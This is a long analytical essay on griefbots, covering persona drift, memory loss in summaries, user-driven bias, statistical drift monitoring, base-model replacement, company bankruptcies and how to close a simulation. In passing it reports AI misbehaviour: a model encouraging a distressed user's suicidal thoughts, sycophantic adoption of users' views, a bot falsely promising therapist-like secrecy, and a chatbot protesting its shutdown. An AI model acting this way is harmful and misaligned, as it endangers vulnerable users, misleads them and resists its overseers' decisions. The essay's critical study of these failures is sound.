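Suppose Nora reads 100 replies from the simulation of Peter. Fifty are faithful, meaning that he would have said something similar, and he would have disagreed with the other 50. She approves 90 per cent of the faithful replies and 80 per cent of the unfaithful ones, which she accepts because she misses him and they sound like him. That gives 45 faithful replies and 40 unfaithful ones, so only 53 per cent of the replies she approved are faithful, compared with 50 per cent of all the replies she read.

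Her rejections are more informative. She rejected 5 faithful replies and 10 unfaithful ones, so two-thirds of the replies she rejected were unfaithful.

Now suppose Nora judges only the wording, approving 90 per cent of the phrases Peter would have used and only 30 per cent of those he wouldn't. Three-quarters of the phrases she approves are then right, and seven in eight of those she rejects are wrong. These rates are invented, but the contrast between them is plausible. Mourners quickly spot a wrong greeting because they heard the person greet them thousands of times, but Nora may never have heard Peter talk about the question she is now asking the simulation.

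A mourner's approval is therefore reasonable evidence about familiar wording and good evidence that the chat is giving her something she wants. It is poor evidence about new opinions, and it can't confirm an event she doesn't remember. She can also compare the replies only with the Peter she knew. A participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, an interview study of attitudes to griefbots, said that a simulation would seem ridiculous if it differed greatly from their memories. But Peter may have been franker with his sister, Joan, than with his wife, Nora, so Joan might recognise a reply that seems wrong to Nora.

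A builder who wants to use Nora's judgement should have her mark replies before she has chatted with the simulation, and have Joan mark the same ones separately. If Nora approves many more replies after a year of daily use, the simulation may have become more like Peter. She may also have corrected it until it says what she likes, or she may now remember Peter partly from the simulation.

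## How a simulation drifts through conversation, memory and correction

The simulation of Peter could drift, meaning that its answers could change over time for reasons unrelated to him. Nora's corrections are one possible cause. The persona instructions can also lose influence during a long conversation, the stored memory can lose or invent details, and the model can adapt its answers to please Nora. All four can happen without any change to the base model, and each needs a different remedy.

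### Persona instructions in long conversations

Many simulations get their persona from a system prompt, instructions that the software places before the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that such instructions can weaken quickly. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions, such as always replying in French. At each round, they replaced one copy's message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the other copy's answer followed its instructions. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less as the rounds went on and began to follow each other's.

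The likely mechanism is attention. To write each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let π be the share that goes to the system prompt. In a smaller model of the same family, π stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped each time the other speaker took a turn. This doesn't prove that falling attention causes drift, but Li and colleagues did reduce drift by raising π. They replaced π with π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent. Smaller values of *k*, which raise π more, also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

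Newer models drift too. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD. Each model filled in a standard symptom questionnaire in character, and three language models filled it in as observers. Between turns 6 and 18 of a neutral chat, the self-ratings hardly changed, but the observers' ratings of the personas with strong symptoms fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. A simulation of Ruth might likewise keep describing itself as blunt long after it had stopped being so.

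The fading depends on the conversation. According to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), it almost disappeared when scripted questions kept raising relevant topics. Observers can score only what appears in a passage, so some of the apparent fading may occur because the subject didn't come up.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Observers scored ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The last column shows how much each remedy slowed the decline once it could take effect.

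| Remedy | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The same, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Advice on the particular behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

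Waiting for a shift before correcting the persona gave no clear advantage over correcting it on a schedule. Specific advice worked much better, but its 87 per cent result may be inflated, because the advice and the final score used the same list of symptoms. The advice also steered each persona back towards its own first few replies. If Ruth's simulation began with the wrong opinion or tone, this method would preserve the mistake, so the builder should base the advice on her real messages.

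Another option is to train the model to stay in character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a small Llama model for each line that a judge model rated as consistent with its persona description. Consistency rose by 59 per cent in open conversation, 21 per cent for simulated students and 38 per cent for simulated mental health patients. Without this training, models playing depressed patients tend to stop sounding depressed within a few turns. A simulation can also be consistent with itself and still be out of character. Before training, the Llama model scored 0.99 out of 1 in open conversation for consistency with its own earlier lines, but only 0.62 for consistency with its persona.

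A sudden change may be a software fault. In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced this to software that sent the persona instructions when a session started but not when it resumed. When the fault was recreated, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instructions every time. Among agents that then went back to chatting normally, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul when asked "who am I talking to right now?", compared with all 17 agents that had continuous instructions. Builders should therefore check what the software sends to the model, because the chat may look normal even when the instructions are missing.

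### Emotional conversations

The subject of a conversation can also move a model out of character. Earlier research at Anthropic on "persona vectors" linked character traits to directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Assistant Axis* used this approach to find the direction that separates a model's default Assistant from 275 other roles. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that had this effect included emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice, both of which occur in a mourner's chat with a griefbot.

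Moving away from the Assistant doesn't bring a model any closer to Peter. It can also be dangerous, as one of the models ended up encouraging a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such behaviour by "activation capping". If *h* is the model's activation and *v* the Assistant direction, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

This raises *h* · *v*, which measures closeness to the Assistant, to the floor τ whenever it falls below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. In tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, capping cut those replies by nearly 60 per cent without reducing the models' abilities. But capping might also make the simulation of Peter sound more like a chatbot, and the researchers didn't test it on simulations of real people.

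### Summaries of summaries

Months of chat are too long to send to the model each time, so many systems keep a summary and rewrite it as the conversation grows. Suppose a model rewrites the summary of Ruth's life every month and keeps each detail with probability 0.98. The expected share left after *n* months is 0.98*ⁿ*:

- after two years, 0.98²⁴ = 62 per cent;
- after five years, 0.98⁶⁰ = 30 per cent.

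This assumes that the model receives only the previous summary, that every detail has the same chance of being lost each month regardless of what happened to the others, and that a lost detail never returns. It also leaves out any details the model invents.

The least realistic assumption is that every detail is equally likely to survive, since Ruth's biscuits come up constantly and the cancelled holiday may not. Suppose half the details survive each month with probability 0.999 and the other half with probability 0.961, which still averages 0.98. After five years 52 per cent of all the details remain, more than with equal chances, but this includes 94 per cent of the familiar ones and only 9 per cent of the rare ones. The simulation would seem to remember Ruth well while losing the episodes that show how she ranks her values.

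*ConCise* (2026) gives a general argument that the loss accumulates. Let *Z* be an early fact, σₖ the summary after *k* rewrites, and *I* the amount of information that one gives about the other. If the software never returns to the source, then

*I*(*Z*; σₖ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*Z*; σₖ),

so rewriting can lose information about the fact but cannot restore it. Notes that the software only adds to, without rewriting earlier entries, avoid this problem.

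How fast details disappear depends heavily on the system. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual instructions for a software project into an 88-turn conversation. After one round of summarising, 91 per cent survived; after two, 62 per cent; and after three, 46 per cent. The model confidently replaced the lost instructions with ordinary defaults. If Ruth's rule against advertising were stored only in a summary, it could disappear in the same way. By contrast, a memory system in *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) lost only about 12 to 13 per cent of rare facts over 20 rewrites, or roughly 0.7 per cent each time. About a quarter of its newly composed entries contained invented details at the start, and that share did not grow.

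Storing the full conversation history preserves facts but can make them harder to find. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. Rewritten summaries lost between 22 and 88 per cent of the facts, depending on the model that wrote them. A system that stored the raw history and searched it lost none, but its accuracy still fell by 29 to 37 percentage points because the search returned similar entries instead of the right one. The replies remained fluent, so a user might not notice. Results varied most when models managed their own notes, with one model losing 76 per cent of the facts and another losing 1 per cent.

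Memory systems can also save false details that came from the AI rather than the user. In *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the AI side of some conversations included false details that the user never confirmed. On the shorter of two datasets, five memory systems saved between 19 and 55 per cent of these details. If a griefbot saved the story about the scarf this way, it could later retrieve the invented story as a family memory.

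A better model may not be able to correct a mistake once the memory has lost the information needed to fix it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could correct a wrong conclusion from an earlier conversation, such as a wrong total. The strongest model always succeeded when the memory had kept the original figures, but every model failed every time when the memory had dropped them. The builder should therefore keep the target's archive unchanged and write each new summary from it instead of from the previous summary. New material from chats should go in a separate file that records whether each item came from the user or the simulation.

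Summarising a long chat doesn't reliably restore the persona either. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 points where coding assistants had compressed their conversations and found almost no average change in drift. Starting a new chat from the original instructions seems a safer way to reset a simulation.

### Adapting to the user

A simulation with a perfect memory of Ruth could still become less like her as it learned more about the niece using it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree more with a user when they have any information about that user, but adopt the user's outlook only if the information reveals it. *PersistBench* (2026) raises the same concern about stored memories, which can lead a model to side with a user's beliefs on questions where those beliefs should make no difference.

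Suppose the niece often complains that her brother is a sponger. The memory system saves this, and months later she asks the simulation whether to lend him money. It answers "Not a penny", which is the niece's opinion in Ruth's voice. Asking the same question without the memories saved from the niece's conversations would show whether they had changed the answer. Some memories should change it. Ruth would want to know if her niece had just lost her job, so the builder needs to remove the niece's opinions but keep the facts about her circumstances.

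The simulation's own replies can reinforce the change. If the software saves "Not a penny" as one of Ruth's opinions, it will look like evidence of her views when the model generates the next reply. The file of evidence about Ruth should exclude everything the simulation generates.

### Corrections that add up to a bias

Users can make a simulation drift towards the person they wish to remember, even if every correction they make is accurate. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 10 make Peter harsher than he was and 10 make him kinder. Nora corrects eight of the harsh ones, because they hurt, and one of the kind ones. Eleven errors remain, down from 20, but nine of them make him too kind. If the model generalises from her corrections, it will probably become kinder on other subjects too.

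The builder can store each correction with its date, its author and any supporting message from Peter. Corrections without a supporting message could still apply in Nora's private chats, but the builder should switch them off when testing the simulation. Asking Nora to review a random sample of replies, including pleasant ones, would reduce the bias. No study seems to measure how mourners' corrections change a griefbot.

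### A procedure for detecting drift

The persona experiments in ordinary conversation lasted between eight rounds and 60 turns. Zhu and colleagues' longest tests covered 200 sessions, and Chen and colleagues' dialogues spanned ten to twenty years of invented lives, but software generated both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed real users for three weeks and studied the effects on them, not on the fidelity of a simulation. Nobody seems to have measured how faithful a simulation of a real person remains over several years. A builder therefore has to monitor each simulation individually:

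1. Before launch, choose about 60 held-out questions with archived answers from the target, and fix their wording. Add a few topics for free conversation, because direct questions can miss fading behaviour.
2. At launch, ask all the questions in ten separate fresh chats. The differences between these runs show the ordinary variation.
3. Have the main user and the bare model answer the same questions, and store their answers.
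4. Every three months, ask the questions again under the three conditions in the table below.
5. Score the answers against the target's archived ones. Have someone who knows the target compare old and new free conversations without knowing which are which.

| Condition | Possible causes of a lower score |
|---|---|
| Fresh chat with the launch prompt and no added memory | A changed base model or setting |
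| Fresh chat with the current memory and corrections | Lost or invented memories, adaptation to the user, or corrections |
| Copy of a long-running chat | Any of these, or instructions losing influence |

The test must not alter the simulation. *SPASM* (2026) sends each test question in a separate call, with the same instructions and a copy of the conversation so far, so the question never enters the real conversation. The builder should also stop the software from saving test answers to memory.

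Suppose Ruth's simulation matched her on an average of 42 out of 60 questions at launch, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between the ten runs. If nothing has changed, a new run should fall within

2.26 × 1.5 × √(1 + 1/10) = 3.6

of that average about 95 per cent of the time. (The 2.26 allows for having only ten runs.) A year later it scores 42 in a fresh chat without added memory, 37 with the current memory and 33 in the long-running chat. The first score is unchanged, so the base model is probably not responsible. The second is five below the launch average, which points to the memory or corrections. The further drop of four suggests that the long conversation has weakened the persona too, though the builder should repeat both runs to be sure.

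If the wrong answers now match the niece's own, the simulation has probably adapted to her. If they match the bare model's, the persona instructions may have lost influence. The builder can remove the corrections and the niece's memories one at a time to see which removal restores the score. Counting how many individual answers have changed is also useful, because five new mistakes and five new matches would leave the total at 42.

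Checking too often causes false alarms. With three conditions and four checks a year, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the 12 results will fall outside the range by luck, if the results are independent.

### When the target changes

A living person can change too. Ruth might say at launch that she would lend a friend £600, then have a bad experience and say two years later that she wouldn't. A simulation that still offers the money is out of date, which is different from drifting, and can be corrected by asking Ruth and adding her new answer with its date. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training treats identity as fixed and could penalise a justified change of mind.

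Ruth should therefore answer the monitoring questions again every year or so. Some of her answers may change only because she is wavering, so she should answer those questions once more before the builder updates the simulation. If the simulation matches neither her old answer nor her new one, the builder can check it for drift.

*AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a digital twin that is updated much more often. Every ten turns, software rewrites the twin's persona notes to keep stable traits and add newly expressed beliefs and preferences. A living owner could correct these notes. If the simulation of Peter used this method, its new beliefs would come from the model or from Nora, and repeated updates would record guesses as part of his character.

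Someone building a simulation of a dead person has to choose whether to fix its knowledge at a cut-off date or update it with later events. A fixed simulation is easier to check, because every opinion it gives should have some basis in records from before the death. But it may upset people, for example by asking after a friend whose funeral they have just attended. An updated simulation can avoid this and talk about a new grandchild, but nobody can check its new opinions.

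A cut-off date in the prompt doesn't remove information about later events from the base model. Zhang and Ma point out that people surveyed during the pandemic were uncertain about it, whereas a model has learned about the period in retrospect. A date may even lead the model to use that later information. The simulation of Peter could therefore show hindsight about an election he didn't live to see. The builder should include a few questions about events after his death in the monitoring set and check that the simulation says it doesn't know.

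As with the simulation of Pereira, new information doesn't have to change the character. Nora can add family news to a separate, dated file under her own name, without changing Peter's opinions. The simulation could then say, "Nora tells me you've had a little girl", and ask about her. If his grandson asks what Peter thinks of the baby's name, it should answer that Peter never heard it.

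## Replacing the model and closing a simulation

Nobody can run the system from *Who are you?* again, because Google has withdrawn the model it used and the researchers have destroyed the archive. Any simulation built on a commercial model can lose that model in the same way. The builder then has to move the target's records to another base model or close the simulation.

### The same records on a new model

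A description of Ruth adjusts whatever the base model would have said anyway. A new model has different defaults, and the same description may shift its answers by a different amount. Suppose the niece asks whether to lend her brother money, and *p* is the probability that the model advises lending. The log odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and telling the model that Ruth puts family first adds something to them. These figures are invented:

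| | Chance of "lend" without the description | Added log odds | Chance of "lend" with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 1.5 | 82% |
| New model | 30% | 0.5 | 41% |

Both models take the description into account, but the old simulation usually advises lending and the new one usually advises against it.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured shifts of this kind for 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, in seven small open models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions. On average, that training multiplied the effect of an attribute by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model. The changes were also uneven. In one model, training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender on every kind of question. The researchers then used the pattern of changes in one model to predict those in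 another. In 40 of 42 attempts, this worked less well than assuming that training had multiplied every effect by the same number. They conclude that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". They tested general attributes, not one person's records, but a builder has no reason to expect a prompt tuned on one model to work equally well on the next.

A new model may also respond differently to news. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) told personas on six models about events in their lives and then retested their personalities. After subtracting the change that occurred on retesting without an event, the average shift was almost six times as large on InternLM3-8B as on GPT-5.5. News of a death in the family might therefore barely affect the simulation of Peter on one model and alter its character on another. A new model also changes what the simulation drifts towards, because *Persistent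 Personas?* (2025) found that personas gradually became more like the model with no persona over long chats.

A builder who replaces the embedding model also has to re-embed the whole archive, because vectors from two embedding models are not comparable. Retrieval may then rank the passages differently and put different episodes of Ruth's life in the prompt.

Fine-tuned weights are harder to move to a new model than a prompt is. LoRA's added matrix *BA* corrects one particular set of original weights, *W*₀. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the software can't add the old *BA* to them. If the dimensions match, the software can add it, but the same position in the matrix may have an unrelated function in the new model. The old *BA* may still work if the developer made the new model by training the old one further, but the builder would have to test it. Providers that offer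 fine-tuning also often keep the resulting weights on their own servers, where the customer can't copy them.

The builder should therefore keep the training material and expect to repeat the training. Alternatively, the builder can start with a model whose weights anyone can download. It may be weaker than the best commercial models, but the builder can keep it unchanged as long as suitable hardware exists.

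### Replika, GPT-4o and Project December

Most people who have experienced a model change were talking to invented companions or a general assistant. Their reactions are evidence about losing a familiar character, not about how faithfully a model simulates a real person.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to take part now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

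*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. The researchers read 100 of the posts that software had classified as sad, and in 40 of them users linked their sadness to losing the companion altogether. People who post on Reddit may be unusually attached or angry, but the posts fit the researchers' explanation that users felt the companion had lost its identity, as though somebody else had taken its place.

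Two experiments tested that explanation by asking users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. In the first, users rated their mourning at 51 if the companion turned cold, or 39 if they could also go back to the old version. In the second, they rated the companion's loss of identity at 46 if it had only become better at understanding language, and at 18 if it had not changed.

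The result for better language matters most for a simulation of a real person. A new model might make the simulation of Peter more like Peter and still upset Nora, because she has grown used to the old version. Users of an invented companion can judge a new version only against the one they know. Nora can also compare the simulation with eleven years of Peter's messages to check whether it has moved away from him or only from what she is used to.

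OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it within days after protests. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the protest's hashtag. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many also objected to losing the choice of model. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the change at Replika provoked stronger expressions of loss than the move to GPT-5.

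OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign and describes how the model changed while it was still available. Two details matter to anyone simulating a real person. First, OpenAI kept a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o from November 2024 for developers, but not of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, so a builder who had tuned a simulation on the later version could not go back to it. Second, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. Mourners who run a griefbot on a general assistant mostly talk about such topics, so the model could change when they most want the person to sound right.

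The one case that directly involved simulations of real people is Project December, where Barbeau had simulated Jessica Pereira. In September 2021, according to Futurism, OpenAI told the project's creator, Jason Rohrer, to either dilute it to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. OpenAI then ended its support. The decision was about the risk of misuse, so it is not evidence of how faithful any simulation was. But it does show that a provider can remove the model a simulation runs on even when the mourner, the family and the site's operator all want to keep the simulation. Putting Pereira's messages and Barbeau's paragraph into another model would have produced a different Jessica, and nobody had set aside test questions to measure the difference.

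### Testing a new model before the switch

Suppose the provider of Ruth's base model announces that it will retire the model. Two weeks is very little time to prepare a test, so the builder should already have stored the old model's answers to the held-out questions. The test then has six steps:

1. Keep the old version running for as long as the provider allows, and save its prompt, settings and archive.
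2. Before seeing any results, decide how much accuracy Ruth's simulation may lose, overall and on the topics that matter most.
3. Put the same held-out questions to both models in fresh chats, with the same prompt and archive.
4. If the new model does badly, adjust the prompt or repeat the fine-tuning, using other questions. Then test it on held-out questions that nobody used for the adjustment.
5. Give someone who knows Ruth pairs of replies to the same messages, one from each model, in random order and without labels. Ask which is more like her.
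6. Let the people whom Ruth's consent record names approve or reject the change, and tell every user before it happens.

Step 3 keeps the prompt unchanged so that any difference comes from the model. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can alter how a persona affects the answers, so changing the prompt and the model together would make it unclear which one caused a difference.

The niece shouldn't be the judge in step 5 if she has used the old simulation for a year, because she may prefer whatever sounds familiar. Ruth's two friends from the depot are better judges if they have never chatted with it.

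Now suppose there are 200 questions. The old model matches Ruth on 146 of them and the new one on 134.

| | New model matches Ruth | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model matches Ruth | 116 | 30 |
| Old model misses | 18 | 36 |

The new model has lost 30 matches and gained 18. McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same questions, uses only these 48 changes:

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0.

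If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.08). That is above the usual threshold of 5 per cent, so the builder has not established that the new model is worse.

Nor has the builder established that it is good enough. The observed loss is 12 questions, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(48 − 12²/200) / 200 = 0.034.

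The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 13. If Ruth and her niece agreed beforehand to accept a loss of up to 5 points, the new model fails, because the true loss could easily be larger. But 200 questions are too few for such a strict limit. If the two models were equally accurate and still disagreed this often, the builder would need about 750 questions for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. Ruling out a 10-point loss would take about 190, but the new model fails that easier test as well.

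The losses may also be concentrated in one topic, which the total would not show. Suppose 14 of the 30 lost matches were on questions about family and money, where the new model gained only 2. On all other topics it lost 16 and gained 16. A split as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests, so the simulation has almost certainly got worse on the subject her niece cares about most. The builder can rely on this result only if they singled out that topic in step 2, because anyone who searches enough topics afterwards will find one with an alarming split.

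Some of the 48 changes may not be caused by the new model. Running the old model a second time shows how many answers change even when the model stays the same.

If the new model fails the test but the old one will become unavailable anyway, the builder can try other models or limit the simulation to subjects on which it still does well. The simulation could also stop speaking as Ruth and quote her messages as a narrator, which depends much less on the model's guesses. If none of these options is acceptable, the builder is left with closing the simulation.

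### When the company fails

A simulation can also end because the company running it runs out of money. The video interview service StoryFile filed for bankruptcy in May 2024, as Archer (2024) reported in *Video AI Startup StoryFile Enters Bankruptcy*. In September the US Trustee's Office, which oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, asked the judge to reject the company's proposed rules for bidders, according to Lever (2024) in *US Trustee Challenges AI Video Co. StoryFile's Sale Plans*. StoryFile (2025) then announced that Key 7 Investment Company had acquired its assets, and promised growth and expanded offerings. That promise leaves open whether the buyer may use a dead relative's interview to develop new products, and whether the family can have it deleted. The families' contracts should have settled both points before the interviews were recorded.

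The dispute over users' data was much more public when Character.AI, a service for creating and chatting with characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The US Trustee asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert to advise the court on selling the data. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court later ordered an ombudsman's review.

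The first offer for Character.AI was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed a day before it bid. The contract depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking them again, and the privacy promises would end once the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Forty-two attorneys general objected. The data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

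On 2 December Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The buyer gets the brand, apps and models, and Disney gets a licence to some of the technology for another $20 million. Character.ai says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will continue to operate under an owner committed to its safety standards. A hearing on 7 and 8 December is to decide whether the sales go ahead, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

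If the court lets users' chats be sold with the platform, a company that the users did not choose will hold them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". A griefbot imitating Nora's dead husband, Peter, could make the same promise, and she might believe it because he always kept her secrets. The builder should test for such promises and make the simulation explain who can read the chat.

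The law firm Spencer Fane notes that a bankruptcy sale may not override the GDPR or California's privacy law. But the GDPR no longer covers Peter's data, so the contract with the company should state that his messages still belong to the family and that the company may not sell them and must delete its copies if it fails. A bankruptcy court might not enforce all of these terms, so Nora should also keep her own copy of the archive, prompt and test questions outside the company.

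### Who may end it, and how much notice to give

Ruth's consent record already settles who may end her simulation. Peter left no instructions, so Nora's simulation of him needs a rule.

It should be easier to end a simulation than to extend it. Each extra year adds more sentences in Peter's name without any new evidence that he would have agreed, while closing it leaves Nora with everything he really wrote. Joan could abuse this rule to take away a comfort she merely dislikes, so she should need evidence of Peter's wishes to close the whole simulation. Anybody should be able to stop using it immediately. If Nora dies, the simulation should close unless she and the family have already agreed on a successor, since otherwise the company would be left to decide alone.

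People need warning before a planned closure. Three months would let Nora save her chats and decide when to have the last one. But if a simulation encourages self-harm or leaks private messages, the builder should suspend it immediately and explain afterwards.

The notice should also make clear whether the ending is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing AI companions. Users who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Some users moved descriptions and old chats to another service to transfer the companion's "essence". One kept reloading an archive even though "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Nora could similarly keep reloading Peter's messages every time a better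 model appeared.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people mourned less when they could go back to an earlier version. But participants in that experiment only imagined an update to a companion that would carry on. The posts came from people dealing with real losses, though the posts can't show that believing in a repair caused the distress. A reasonable approach is to offer the old version for a fixed period after a change of model, but not after a closure. The builder should also avoid vague announcements. In the same experiment, people whose companion had not changed scored higher for mourning when they could go back, 16 instead of 8, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

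### What to delete and what to keep

Switching off the chat leaves a good deal behind. For Peter's simulation, the builder and Nora could agree on the following:

| Material | At closing |
|---|---|
| Peter's original messages | Nora keeps hers. The company deletes its copy. |
| Prompt, summaries and retrieval index | The company deletes them, because they repeat or encode what he wrote. |
| Fine-tuned weights and any cloned spoken voice | The company deletes every copy, because these can produce new speech. |
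| Nora's chats with the simulation | Nora may keep a labelled copy. The company deletes its own. |
| Test scores and the consent record | The builder keeps them, without quotations from private messages. |

Backups often remain after the main files are deleted, so the company should give a date by which it will overwrite them. If it used an outside model provider, it should also find out how long that provider stores prompts.

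The labels on Nora's chats matter more as time passes. She knows which sentences Peter wrote, but a grandchild who finds the files in thirty years may not. Every generated reply should carry a label in the file itself, and the family should store the chats separately from Peter's real messages. Otherwise the scarf that a griefbot probably invented could end up in a family history as fact.

Destroying the archive behind *Who are you?* protected the people in it but left other researchers with only the prompt template. There is little reason to keep a private griefbot's archive for research. In a research project, participants should choose before the study begins whether another team may use their records to check the study.

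### Proposals for a farewell

When Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote in early 2026, no major companion service had designed an ending. Users sometimes made their own, such as the digital funerals they held when an app called Soulmate shut down in 2023. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend a dignified procedure for retiring griefbots, which might include a ceremony. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions with a limited life that users know about from the start, and endings that direct people towards human relationships. One of their designs is a cloud, which they made less human to discourage attachment. Their designs are sketches to prompt discussion, and the cloud wouldn't suit a simulation of Peter. But the simulation could have a closing date from the first day, and Nora could plan to spend the evening after the last chat with a friend.

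A generated goodbye is riskier. NDTV reported that when Rohrer told Samantha, one of Project December's built-in characters, that OpenAI was shutting it down, the reply included "Why are they doing this to me?" A language model could plausibly continue such a scene by pleading. If the simulation of Peter pleaded with Nora to keep it running, she might feel that she was killing him. Even a gentle farewell would contain last words that Peter never said, and she might come to remember them as his.

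The builder should therefore turn off generated replies before the final message. The builder can explain in a notice, in their own name, that the simulation has closed, and Nora can choose something Peter himself wrote to go beneath it. Ruth can do better by writing her own last message now and sealing it until her simulation closes.
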